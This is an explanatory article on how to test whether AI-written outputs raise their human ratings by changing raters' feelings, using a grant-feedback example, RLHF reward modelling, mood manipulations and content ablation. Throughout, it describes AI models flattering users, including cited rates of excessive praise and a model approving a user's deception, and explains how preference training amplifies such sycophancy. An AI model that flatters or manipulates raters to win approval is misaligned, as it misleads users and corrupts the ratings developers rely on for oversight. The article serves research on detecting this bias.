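# Detecting when an AI output influences its rating by changing the rater's state

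## Ratings, rater states and the question a study must answer

Developers of AI systems ask people to rate the text the systems write, and they use the ratings to compare and train the systems. The text is the output, the person who judges it is the rater, and the rater's recorded judgment, either a score or a choice between two outputs, is the verdict.

A rating should reflect how good the output is. It may also reflect how the rater felt while judging, and sometimes the output itself caused that feeling. A rater who feels flattered, alarmed or rushed by a text may score it differently from one who read the same claims and advice in neutral wording. Rating data rarely include a record of how the rater felt.

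### From verdicts to training

The best-known way to train on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out its three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses.
2. Raters compare outputs that answer the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and it assigns every output a single number.
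3. Developers train the language model to write outputs that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

During the third stage the reward model stands in for the raters. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer output y to output y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

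Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The formula has no term for the rater's reason. Suppose two outputs are equally useful, but one makes raters feel good about themselves and so wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. The fitted gap rises from 0 to about 0.12, just as it would if that output were slightly more useful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a shift of this size and then trace its effect in the third stage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured output over the other by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

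*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training makes a trait more common if, among the outputs the starting model would write for a given prompt, those with the trait earn a higher average reward than those without it. Under heavier training, the outputs with the highest rewards count for more, and a few of them can determine whether the trait becomes more or less common. The paper is about sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, but the proof applies to any trait, such as opening a reply with praise. Training amplifies a bias already present in the reward, and that bias comes from the raters' choices.

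Researchers have studied length more than any other trait. The 2026 paper *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reviews the evidence and reports that outputs grow longer under preference training because longer ones win comparisons, and that length accounts for much of the measured improvement. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI responses on a scale from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of the twelve features they measured.

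Longer answers may get higher ratings because they contain more information. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested the effect of length without added information, though on text written by people. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and padded them with repeated headings, copied abstracts and other filler, which raised their mean length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to see either a padded review or an original. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

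Researchers can count an output's words after it has been rated, but the rater's feelings are harder to recover. A typical RLHF dataset contains the prompt, the outputs and the choice, often with a timestamp. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that direct measures of the rater's state are usually missing.

### Induced state and outside state

Rater state means the rater's feelings and attention at the time of judging. Examples are pride, anxiety, anger and time pressure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term in much the same way, for a rater's current "affect, attention, and regulation". They focus mostly on working conditions and hypothesize that raters under sustained strain might come to prefer outputs that comfort them. They have a plan for testing this but no rater data so far.

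The induced state is the part of the rater's state that reading the output caused. The rest is the outside state, which includes strain from low pay or a long shift, because that strain would be present whichever output came next.

Psychologists make nearly the same distinction between incidental and integral emotion. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with someone walking through a park on a sunny day who is stopped by a charity worker and shown a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing starvation. The walker's feelings about the photograph are integral to the decision about donating, and the good mood from the weather is incidental to it. Both are likely to affect the donation. The walker does not experience them as two separate feelings and may mistake the effect of the sunshine for a response to the child. A rater can make the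 same mistake, so a report of feeling proud is not a direct measure of the state the output induced. Some of that pride may have been there before the output appeared.

Some authors call an emotion integral when it is relevant to the decision, whatever its source. Cavanaugh, Bettman and colleagues (2007), in *Appraising the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, distinguish relevance from source. In their medical example, a patient weighing a treatment's side effects against its benefits becomes anxious because of the decision itself. The anxiety may be relevant, as a sign that the decision is important. It may also push the patient toward whichever way of deciding is least upsetting, which has no bearing on which treatment is better. "Induced" and "outside" refer only to an emotion's source, not to whether its influence on a verdict is a fault.

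Establishing the source of a rater's state can still take some care. Time pressure from an employer's deadline is an outside state, but it is induced if the rater starts to rush because the output warns that a submission window closes within the hour. Irritation left over from the previous output in a batch counts as an outside state for the next one. Cavanaugh and colleagues similarly note that a shopper's annoyance at finding one product out of stock becomes an incidental emotion in their next purchase.

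### The grant-proposal example

The discussion uses one hypothetical example throughout. A researcher asks an AI system for feedback on a draft grant proposal. The reply begins by calling the researcher an unusually original thinker whose work stands out in the field. It then says that the sample is too small for the main comparison and that the budget omits the second year of fieldwork, and advises moving the aims to the first page. The researcher rates the feedback from 0 to 100.

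This reply is the original. The stripped version leaves out the praise but keeps the criticisms and advice, which are the substance of the feedback, meaning the content that bears on what the researcher asked for. The suspected state is pride, which the study scores from 0 to 10. Many researchers take part, each with their own proposal, and each reads one of the two versions, chosen at random.

Praise is a realistic thing to test. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products, as distinct from agreement and emotional validation. A system can tell a user that an argument fails and still call the user brilliant. The paper counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. By that standard, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3%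 of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Feedback on a proposal is probably closer to moral reasoning, since both require judging the quality of someone's thinking. The paper also cites research, going back to 1997, in which praise from computers affected people's feelings and evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere.

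Three letters describe the study:

- **T** is the version: 1 for the original, 0 for the stripped version.
- **M** is the rater's state, here pride from 0 to 10.
- **Y** is the verdict, here the score from 0 to 100.

Two paths lead from T to Y. The first runs through M, where the praise makes the researcher prouder and the pride raises the score. The second bypasses M. The researcher might take the praise as a sign that the system understood the proposal, or think that a reviewer who mentions strengths is being fair, and give a higher score for that reason without feeling any prouder. This second path can also lower the score, if the researcher regards the opening as padding.

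M includes outside pride as well as induced pride. A researcher who won a prize that morning will have a high M whichever version they see. Because the versions are assigned at random, such researchers should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average M estimates how much pride the praise induced.

### The question in three parts

A study of this kind has to answer three things:

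1. Does the emotional content change the verdict?
2. Does the emotional content change the rater's state?
3. Does the change of state cause the change of verdict?

Suppose that researchers who read the original give an average score of 72 and report average pride of 7, while those who read the stripped version average 64 and 5. Leaving chance variation aside, subtraction answers parts 1 and 2 by showing that the praise added 8 points to the score and 2 points to pride. Part 3 remains open because the same four averages fit more than one explanation. Each extra point of pride may add 4 points to the score, in which case pride explains the whole difference. Or pride may have no effect on the score, and all 8 points may come from researchers who concluded that the system had understood their work.

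Checking whether prouder researchers gave higher scores does not settle whether pride influenced the scores. Someone with a strong proposal may feel proud of it and also receive better feedback on it. Pride and scores would then rise together even if pride had no influence on the scores.

Published experiments with AI systems have mostly addressed part 1. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two experiments rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy topics with one of four versions of the same AI model. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful received a mean respect rating of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But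 the four sets of instructions varied agreement and tone together, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which of the two lowered the ratings. They report results for respect, trust and satisfaction but not for how proud or annoyed participants felt, so their study cannot address parts 2 and 3.

Goldberg and colleagues provide the closest real counterpart to the grant proposal. They also asked authors at the same conference to score the reviews of their own papers, and they matched 418 pairs of scores. In each pair, the same author had scored two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and their average scores from people other than the authors were within a point of each other. Authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale.

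Hurt pride is an obvious explanation, but the study did not measure feelings, and other explanations are possible. An author who believes in a paper has some reason to think that a reviewer who rejected it misunderstood it. The recommendations were also not assigned at random. The matching allowed a gap of up to one point in the outsiders' scores, so part of the difference could reflect a real difference in quality.

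### Why correct answers are no way out

For some tasks, a rater's verdict can be checked independently. Code can be run against tests, and a proof can be run through a proof checker. If raters consistently prefer wrong answers that come with a compliment, comparing their verdicts with the correct answers will expose the problem. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with rewards learned from preferences, where the raters' choices are themselves the standard and a bias in the reward reflects a bias in the raters.

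Feedback on a grant proposal has no answer key. The funder's decision cannot be used to score the feedback, because it concerns the proposal and depends on who else applied. Experts could score the feedback instead, but experts disagree. Goldberg and colleagues found that two evaluators who scored the same two reviews ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring. Experts can also share a bias. In the padding experiment, the senior reviewers, who oversee the other reviewers, also favoured the padded versions, by 0.39 points.

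Outsiders have one advantage as raters, because praise of somebody else's work gives them little to be proud of. In the same conference data, the scores that outsiders gave reviews did not vary strongly with how favourable the review was. But outsiders also know less about the paper than its authors do, so when the two groups disagree, the reason may be what the authors know rather than how they feel.

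Developers often test a reward model by checking how well it predicts verdicts held out from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check cannot reveal a bias when the held-out verdicts come from the same population of raters as the training verdicts, affected in the same way. For example, a reward model that has learned to score flattery highly will predict the choices of flattered raters well.

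Asking raters for their reasons is not much more reliable. In the data Chen and colleagues analysed, people's stated priorities were a poor guide to how much length counted in their ratings, and the reasons they gave for a choice matched the qualities they perceived in the response more closely than its measurable features. A researcher who says the feedback was helpful may be honestly reporting an impression that the praise helped create.

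A correct answer could show that a score was too high, but not why the rater gave it. The reason might be pride, ignorance or the fluency of the prose. Part 3 is about the cause. Comparing the original with the stripped version doesn't require an answer key, because both contain the same criticisms and advice. A difference in average score must therefore come from something else that differs between the two texts.

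## Why changing mood or deadlines from outside misses the output's own influence

An obvious way to find out whether feelings affect verdicts is to change the feelings and see whether the verdicts move. In an outside-variation test, an experimenter changes them by some means other than the output:

1. The experimenter picks an output and keeps its text fixed.
2. A random half of the raters watch a cheerful film first, or work to a short deadline. The other half do not.
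3. Both halves rate the output, and the experimenter compares their average verdicts.

If the averages match, the output passes. The test shows whether verdicts on that output change when something other than the output changes the rater's state. A pass doesn't rule out that the output raised its own rating by affecting the rater's feelings, because everyone in the test read the same output.

### The example in numbers

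Take the grant proposal again, with a new set of numbers. T is again 1 for the original and 0 for the stripped version, M is pride and Y is the score. Let Z be 1 if the researcher first saw a cheerful film and 0 if not. Suppose that

M = 3 + 2T + Z

Y = 50 + 3M + T

Everyone starts with 3 points of pride. The praise adds 2 and the film adds 1. Each point of pride then adds 3 points to the score, and the praise adds 1 more point by routes that bypass pride. This gives four scores:

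| | With film | Without film | Film effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 66 | 3 |
| Stripped version | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| Gap between versions | 7 | 7 | |

An outside-variation test on the original compares 69 with 66 and finds a 3-point film effect. The 7-point gap between versions never enters the comparison, because the praise is present in both arms. Putting the first equation into the second makes this plain:

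Y = 59 + 7T + 3Z

The test holds T at 1 and changes Z, so the 7 is in both scores and cancels when they are subtracted. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate of the 3 more precise but would not help measure the 7. If the praise added 4 points of pride instead of 2, the original would score 75 with the film and 72 without it, and the test would still find a difference of 3.

The stripped version's rating also moves by 3 points. An experimenter who saw only how much the film changed each rating could not tell which text contained the praise.

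The film is also less worrying than the praise when raters choose between outputs. It raises the ratings of both versions by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, whereas the praise raises only the rating of the version that contains it. A reward model learns from the difference between outputs' ratings, so in this example the test detects a shift that would not alter training and misses one that would. An outside state can alter choices too, but only if it favours one kind of output over another, as when tired raters come to prefer short answers.

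### Raters may discount the film and not the praise

The film may not even move the score if the researchers know why they feel cheerful. Suppose they recognise the film's contribution to their pride and discount it, so that the score depends on M − Z instead of M. The original then scores 66 with or without the film, and passes. The stripped version scores 59 both times, so the gap is still 7.

The best-known evidence for this kind of discounting comes from two 1983 experiments, which Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe in *Mood as Information*. In the first, participants sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and wrote a detailed account of a happy or sad event in their lives. The experimenters had told some of them that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about side effects. Participants then rated their satisfaction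 with life. Recalling a sad event had little effect on those ratings when participants could blame the room for their low mood.

In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned students on the first sunny days of spring or during a rainy period. Students reported more satisfaction with their lives on the sunny days, but only if the interviewer had not drawn attention to the weather. Even a casual question about it at the start of the call removed the difference.

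In both experiments, pointing to a source changed ratings only among people in a sad mood. The results therefore give stronger support for discounting with a gloomy film or an irritating deadline than with the cheerful film in the example.

Larger studies have also cast doubt on the weather result. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) discusses an analysis of about 90,000 answers to an Australian household survey that found essentially no effect of weather on life satisfaction. An analysis of a million Americans found none either, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. People married in the past year and people widowed in the past year differ by about 1.5 points on the same scale, so 1.7 is implausibly large for a change in the weather.

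These analyses weaken the claim that weather changes how satisfied people say they are, but they bear less directly on discounting. Schwarz pointed out to Simonsohn that the 1983 study concerned the misattribution of mood, and that the later analyses did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory behind the study may still be right, and adds that weather has a very small effect on mood. If so, the surveys also vary mood from outside, but too weakly, and their null results are little evidence of what a stronger mood would do.

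Västfjäll and colleagues, however, review evidence that chronically anxious people rely on their current mood even after someone has pointed out its true source. They also report that knowing the source seems to limit a mood's influence on judgment without reducing the mood itself, as measured by activity in the facial muscles. If a questionnaire shows that the film made raters cheerful but their verdicts stay the same, it would therefore be wrong to conclude that cheerfulness cannot affect a verdict, because the raters may have known that the film caused their cheerfulness.

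Praise in an output is harder to discount in this way. A researcher who asks where their pride came from will correctly answer that it came from the feedback they are rating, so they have no reason to dismiss the feeling as irrelevant. Schwarz and Clore make a related point that people can be in a bad mood about nothing in particular, but they are angry about something, so they are less likely to mistake anger for a response to something else. By the same reasoning, pride in a prize won that morning should stay attached to the prize, while pride produced by the feedback is already attached to the feedback. If raters do treat the two this way, a test that varies the rater's state from outside will tend to understate how much a state induced by the output can affect its rating.

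### Other ways to miss the effect

The film may change a different feeling from the one that affects the score. If praise raises the score by making raters proud, and a comedy makes them cheerful but no prouder, the original scores 66 in both arms and passes. Västfjäll and colleagues cite work in which fear and anger, aroused by something unrelated, had different effects on judgments of risk. Pleasant feelings may also differ in their effects.

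The evidence for pride itself is weak. In *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?*, Saito, Motoki and colleagues (2019) had 79 students write about an event that had made them feel pride, awe or nothing in particular, then rate the competence of strangers in short stories about spilled coffee. The pride group gave an average rating of 5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.36 in the awe group and 4.25 in the neutral group. The groups did not differ reliably in how pleasant they felt, so an experimenter who had used awe to stand in for positive feeling would have found no effect. A preregistered online replication with 108 people did not reproduce the effect of pride, and a third study, with 290 people, failed to produce the intended emotions at all. That last failure is a common hazard of tests that change the rater's state from outside, because every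 output will pass if the film meant to change raters' feelings has no effect on them.

The output may also have already raised the feeling to the point where more of it no longer changes the score. Suppose pride raises the score only up to a level of 5. The original reply alone brings researchers to 5, so it scores 66 with or without the film. The stripped version leaves them at 3, and the film raises its score from 59 to 62. The flattering reply therefore passes the test and the plain one fails, so an experimenter who used the test to screen outputs would keep the wrong one.

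Västfjäll and colleagues argue that an outside mood has little effect on a judgment when the thing being judged arouses strong feelings of its own. In a study of charitable giving that they describe, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the recipient was an unidentified victim. Mood made no such difference when the recipient was a named individual in a photograph. This is only one study, which they call initial support, but it points to a risk that ratings of the most emotional outputs may look the most robust in tests that change the rater's mood from outside.

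Moods induced from outside can also push ratings in opposite directions. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers judged funny film clips more favorably after a film that put them in a bad mood than after one that put them in a good mood, apparently because they compared the clips with the earlier film. People who suspect their mood is biasing them may also overcorrect. If a cheerful film raises half the raters' scores by 3 points and lowers the other half's by 3, the average stays the same and the output passes the test, even though the film changed every score.

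An employer who sets a five-minute deadline for each output reduces the rater's reading time. A reply warning a researcher that a grant's submission window closes within the hour doesn't change the rater's time, but it gives the researcher a reason to worry about the grant and to value whatever can be fixed quickly. A rater on a short deadline may skim past that warning. Verdicts could therefore stay the same under the employer's deadline but change a lot in response to the written one, or the reverse.

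The timing also differs, because a film or a deadline affects the rater from the first line of the output, while an emotional passage has no effect until the rater reaches it. This matters because feelings can change how carefully people read. Schwarz and Clore report experiments in which sad participants worked through the arguments in a message and happy participants did not. A cheerful film might make a researcher read the criticisms of the proposal less closely, but praise in the final paragraph would come after the researcher had read them.

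### An experiment that varied both sources

Few experiments change both the rater's mood from outside and the emotional content of the material. Duer, Weiler and Jacobsen (2026) did both in *Bad Beauty*, using photographs of environmental pollution. They randomly assigned 501 people to read one of three texts: funny passages from children's essays, an account of two executions by electric chair, or a neutral extract about changing ideas of the universe. Participants then rated the beauty of 25 photographs from 1 to 7. Each participant saw only one kind of caption beside the photographs, either general information about the place or a description of the damage to the environment.

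The captions about damage lowered the beauty ratings by half a standard deviation. People who had read the funny passages gave ratings a quarter of a standard deviation higher than people who had read about the executions, but the effect of mood across all three groups was only marginally significant. If Duer and colleagues had given everyone the same captions, their study would have been an outside-variation test, and its results would have suggested that feelings have a small and doubtful influence on these ratings. They found the larger effect because they also varied the photographs' captions.

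The comparison does not show that feelings from the material are twice as powerful as feelings from elsewhere. The two kinds of caption differed in information as well as emotion, and someone who learns that a lake is toxic may find it less beautiful without feeling any worse. Participants also read the mood text once, before they began, but saw a caption next to every photograph as they rated it. Duer and colleagues suggest that the captions overshadowed the mood, and that a stronger mood manipulation might have produced a clearer effect.

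### States produced by working conditions

Outside states are worth studying for their own sake, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have made the most detailed proposal for doing so in preference data. One source of the strain that concerns them is labelling violent or abusive material. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by letting the reward depend on the rater's state s:

P(y over y′ in state s) = σ(r(y, s) − r(y′, s))

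The training data then reflect the average of this probability over all the raters' states. If a fraction f of the verdicts come from raters in a shifted state, and that state changes the probability of preferring y by δ, the average moves by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. This is the same shift as earlier, and it widens the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

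They predict that strained raters will favour outputs that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. If so, models trained on those ratings should write this way when prompted about trauma or loneliness, and much less when asked neutral questions. To test this, they propose giving a model 200 prompts in four categories, collecting at least five responses to each, and measuring features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. Their planned pilot would apply this test to three successive training stages of one openly available model.

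The audit examines what models write, so even if it found the predicted pattern, it wouldn't show that strain among raters was the cause. Deliberate design or different training data could also produce the pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and call for data on individual raters or controlled experiments, including a comparison of ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions. Such an experiment would be an outside-variation test, which suits strain of this kind.

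It would not help with states that an output induces, because the model's formula uses the same mix of rater states whichever two outputs the raters compare. When an output makes its readers proud, the mix depends on the output. Distress caused by a prompt about self-harm does not depend on the output in this way, because both outputs in the pair answer the same prompt.

### Why averaging over raters does not help

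The average effect of chance moods, such as those from winning a prize or sleeping badly, shrinks as the number of raters grows, provided the moods are independent and have no consistent direction. Developers often hope that individual moods will cancel out in this way, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a consistent shift does not shrink, even when the raters are independent. Shared conditions also make verdicts less informative. In their illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The shift stays the same size but becomes harder to measure.

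Everyone who reads the original reads the praise, so the state it induces is shared. In the formula above, f is then close to 1, and a change of 3 percentage points in each reader's preference affects the average as much as a change of 15 points in a fifth of them. Readers will respond differently, and some may find the praise irritating, but averaging removes those differences and keeps the mean response. In the worked example, a thousand researchers per version would still give averages of 66 and 59.

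Agreement among raters is no safeguard either. If the praise moves most of them in the same direction, it can make them agree more.

### What the test is good for

An outside-variation test is still the right way to measure how working conditions affect scores. Suppose one group of raters scores a model's outputs in the morning and another group scores a rival model's outputs at the end of a long shift. If the time of day alone moves scores by 3 points, the comparison between the models is off by 3 points. The developer can detect this by varying the shift while holding the outputs fixed, then correct it by changing the schedule or mixing both models' outputs in every session.

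If the test also measures pride, it can provide part of an estimate of how induced states affect the score. In the example, the film raises pride by 1 point and the score by 3, which suggests that each point of pride adds 3 points to the score, provided that the film affects the score only through pride. The test cannot show that the praise adds 2 points of pride, and multiplying 2 by 3 to get an effect of 6 points requires further assumptions.

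The test is most informative when the experimenter runs it on both versions of the reply, as in the table of four scores, and checks whether the film changes the gap between their scores. With the ceiling described earlier, for example, the gap is 7 points without the film and 4 with it, which would suggest that the film and the praise act on the same feeling. But this design requires a second version of the reply that differs from the original in its emotional content and in as little else as possible.

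## Writing a version without the emotional content

Content ablation means removing one kind of content from an output to see what the removal does to the verdict. A researcher can strip a gruesome photograph by printing it in black and white, but stripping a text means rewriting it, and a rewrite can easily change more than the emotion. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every claim, reason and piece of advice in the output, and note how strongly the output puts each one.
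2. Mark the wording that praises, alarms, hurries or consoles the reader.
3. Delete the marked wording, or reword it neutrally where it also carries an item on the list.
4. Ask people who do not know the study's purpose to check that every item survives and that the rewrite adds nothing.
5. Match the two versions in length, layout and readability.
6. Assign raters to versions at random, so that each rater reads only one.

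The researcher has to write the list before the rewrite, because a list written afterward can easily omit an item that the rewrite has already lost. Any wording added in step 5 goes back to the checkers.

### The steps applied to a short passage

Suppose the feedback on the grant proposal includes this passage:

> You are an unusually original thinker, and this proposal stands out in the field. The main comparison is in serious trouble, though, because 24 participants are too few to detect the difference you predict. Don't lose heart. Everyone struggles with this. The budget also leaves out the second year of fieldwork. Move the aims to the first page right away, since reviewers look for them there.

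The list has six items: (1) the main comparison has a major weakness, (2) because 24 participants are too few to detect the predicted difference; (3) other applicants have the same problem; (4) the budget omits a year of fieldwork; (5) the aims should move to the first page, (6) because reviewers look there.

Four pieces of wording are emotional, and two of them also carry an item on the list:

| Original wording | Effect on the reader | Treatment |
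|---|---|---|
| "You are an unusually original thinker, and this proposal stands out in the field" | Praises | Delete |
| "is in serious trouble" | Alarms, and says how bad the flaw is | "has a major weakness" |
| "Don't lose heart, because everyone struggles with this" | Consoles, and says the flaw is common | "This weakness is common among applicants" |
| "right away" | Hurries | Delete |

These changes cut the passage from 66 words to 47. A new opening sentence that only names the topics brings it back to 65:

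> The main comparison has a major weakness because 24 participants are too few to detect the difference you predict. This problem is common among applicants. The budget also leaves out the second year of fieldwork. I suggest moving the aims to the first page, where reviewers look for them.

This version removes the praise, alarm, urgency and consolation together, so any of them could explain a difference in score. To study pride alone, a researcher would replace only the original's opening sentence.

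Searching for emotional vocabulary is not enough in step 2. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news report on sycophancy research, describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. The wording is almost academic, but it implies that the user's motives were good. Whoever marks the text should consider how each phrase affects the reader.

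### Who rewrites and who checks

A language model can quickly produce a version without the emotional content, but it may add emotion while it edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared revisions of essays by people and by models. Human editors typically changed the density of words for each emotion by less than 5%. The models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. These were general revisions, and a model told to remove emotion would probably do better, but its work still needs checking.

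*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in emails. When models rewrote emails by human players, they made them more formal and more empathetic. Few emails from either source were both formal and low in empathy, which is roughly the style a stripped version needs. When people wrote with little empathy, they were often also curt or dismissive. A stripped version may therefore be too warm if a model writes it and too rude if a person does.

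The checkers in step 4 receive the list and one version at a time, without being told whether it is the original. For each item, they record whether the version contains it and how strongly it is stated. They also write down anything in the version that is missing from the list. Someone who knows the purpose, or who wrote the rewrite, is more likely to think the rewrite still contains an item that was lost.

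A rewrite can fail by losing content or by leaving the emotion in place. *Style over Substance?* (2026) studies how language models review scientific papers reworded to sound more or less confident. It guards against both kinds of failure by checking that each rewrite keeps the scientific content and makes the intended change in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the unconfident one in 21.0% of cases, and did the reverse in 2.8%. Without the content check, findings lost from the unconfident versions could explain this difference.

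When the raters are people, readers can do the second check. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on trust in conversational AI, participants who received the warm versions of the answers rated them as warmer than other participants rated theirs. In the grant example, a separate group could rate how flattering each version is. If the group finds both versions equally flattering, comparing them can't reveal much about praise.

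### Why length and layout must match

Cutting emotional wording makes a text shorter, and raters tend to prefer longer texts. Chen and colleagues found a difference of 5.56 points for one standard deviation of extra length, close to the 7 points that praise added in the previous section's example. If the stripped version were much shorter, length alone could explain a good part of a gap that size.

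That figure is an association and may overstate the effect of length alone, since participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. The association fell to 1.84 points in later turns, where people rated two responses from the same model. The data also date from late 2023, when the median response was only 57 words. But in the padding experiment with conference reviews, which assigned length at random, length had an effect even when the extra words added nothing, so it would be unsafe to leave the grant passage at 47 words.

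The stripped version should also keep the original's layout, including any bullet points, because Chen and colleagues found that one standard deviation more lists and headings went with 1.93 extra points. Neutral rewording can accidentally change readability by replacing short, familiar phrases with stiff ones, so "You'll run out of money" should not become "a budgetary shortfall is foreseeable".

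The sentence added to restore the length can itself change the substance. An opening that names the topics may improve it slightly by helping the reader follow what comes next. Repeating a criticism would be worse, because it would give that criticism more weight. If no harmless filler exists, the researcher can accept a small difference in length and correct for it statistically, along with some of the other unintended changes that rewriting makes.

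### Why raters should be assigned at random

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), a study of the tone of AI explanations, shows why random assignment to versions matters. Participants did the tasks with neutral explanations, then repeated them with explanations in another tone, which was assigned at random. Because the neutral version always came first, a change between the two rounds could come from the tone or from doing the tasks a second time.

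An alternative to rewriting replies is to adjust existing ratings for emotional style. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers, has tried this. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a statistical model that adjusts for the number of emojis in each answer and for its sentiment, on five levels from very negative to very positive. This method can cover far more replies than rewriting can. But Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. If better models also write more cheerfully, the adjustment can score them too low. Comparing two versions of the same reply avoids this problem because their substance is the same.

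### Adding consideration instead of removing emotion

The closest published use of this method is *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), in which Isley, Gaebler and colleagues made replies more considerate, rather than removing emotional content, while trying to keep the conclusions the same. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the top-ranked comment, which said that the poster was in the wrong, to be more receptive. Receptive language hedges claims, acknowledges the other person's view, points out agreement and puts things positively, while still disagreeing.

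The rewrites scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than the originals on an automated measure of receptiveness. A second model classified 97.9% of them as keeping the original conclusion about who was at fault.

The prompt also required the rewriting model to keep the commenter's reasons and advice, but the automated check covered only the conclusion. This matters for a text like the grant passage, which has six items to preserve. If each item independently had a 97.9% chance of being kept, only about 88% of rewrites would keep all six.

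For their preregistered experiment, Isley and colleagues chose 100 replies, half written by people and half by models, and screened them by hand to confirm that each rewrite reached the same conclusion as the original. Each of 200 participants saw five posts, read the original reply and the rewrite for each post side by side in random order, and rated the quality of both from 1 to 7. The rewritten human replies scored 1.50 points higher than the originals (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.67), and the rewritten model replies scored 0.13 points higher (0.02 to 0.24).

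Length does not explain these differences. The rewrites were 6.5 words longer on average for the human replies and 0.6 words shorter for the model replies. Isley and colleagues also fitted the equation

ΔY = α + β × ΔWords + ε

where ΔY is the rewrite's rating minus the original's, ΔWords is the difference in word count, and ε is the remaining variation. The constant α estimates the difference in rating between two replies of equal length. It came to 1.51 points for the human replies and 0.14 for the model replies, almost the same as the unadjusted figures.

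The gap between 1.50 and 0.13 is partly due to how receptive the original replies were. The models' originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones, and participants' preference for the rewrite weakened as the original became more receptive. The human comments could be harsh, such as one that told a parent to "grow up". Some of the 1.50 points may also reflect a preference for polished prose. A model rewrote the human comments, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have been more fluent, whereas the models were rewriting their own replies.

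The experiment shows that a reply's wording can change participants' verdicts even when its conclusion stays the same. It was not designed to study rater state and did not measure how participants felt. They were judging advice to a stranger, so the criticism gave them little reason to feel hurt. Sympathy for the poster's side does not explain the preference, because participants who thought the poster was in the wrong liked the rewritten human replies at least as much, with a gain of 1.66 points.

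The side-by-side layout would not suit a study of induced states, because a participant who has read both replies is affected by both while rating either one. The layout does remove differences between raters from the comparison, which makes small effects on quality easier to detect.

Isley and colleagues also found a practical reason to edit a finished text rather than generate a new one. When they asked two models to answer receptively from the start, the answers became more favourable to the user as well as kinder. They measured favourability with a score that equals 0.5 when a model assigns the same fault whether the user or a neutral narrator tells the story, and rises when it assigns the user less fault. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote an ordinary answer first and then reworded it, the scores were 0.48 and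 0.50. A researcher who asks an AI system for new feedback "without the flattery" may likewise get different criticisms.

### Varying tone and substance separately

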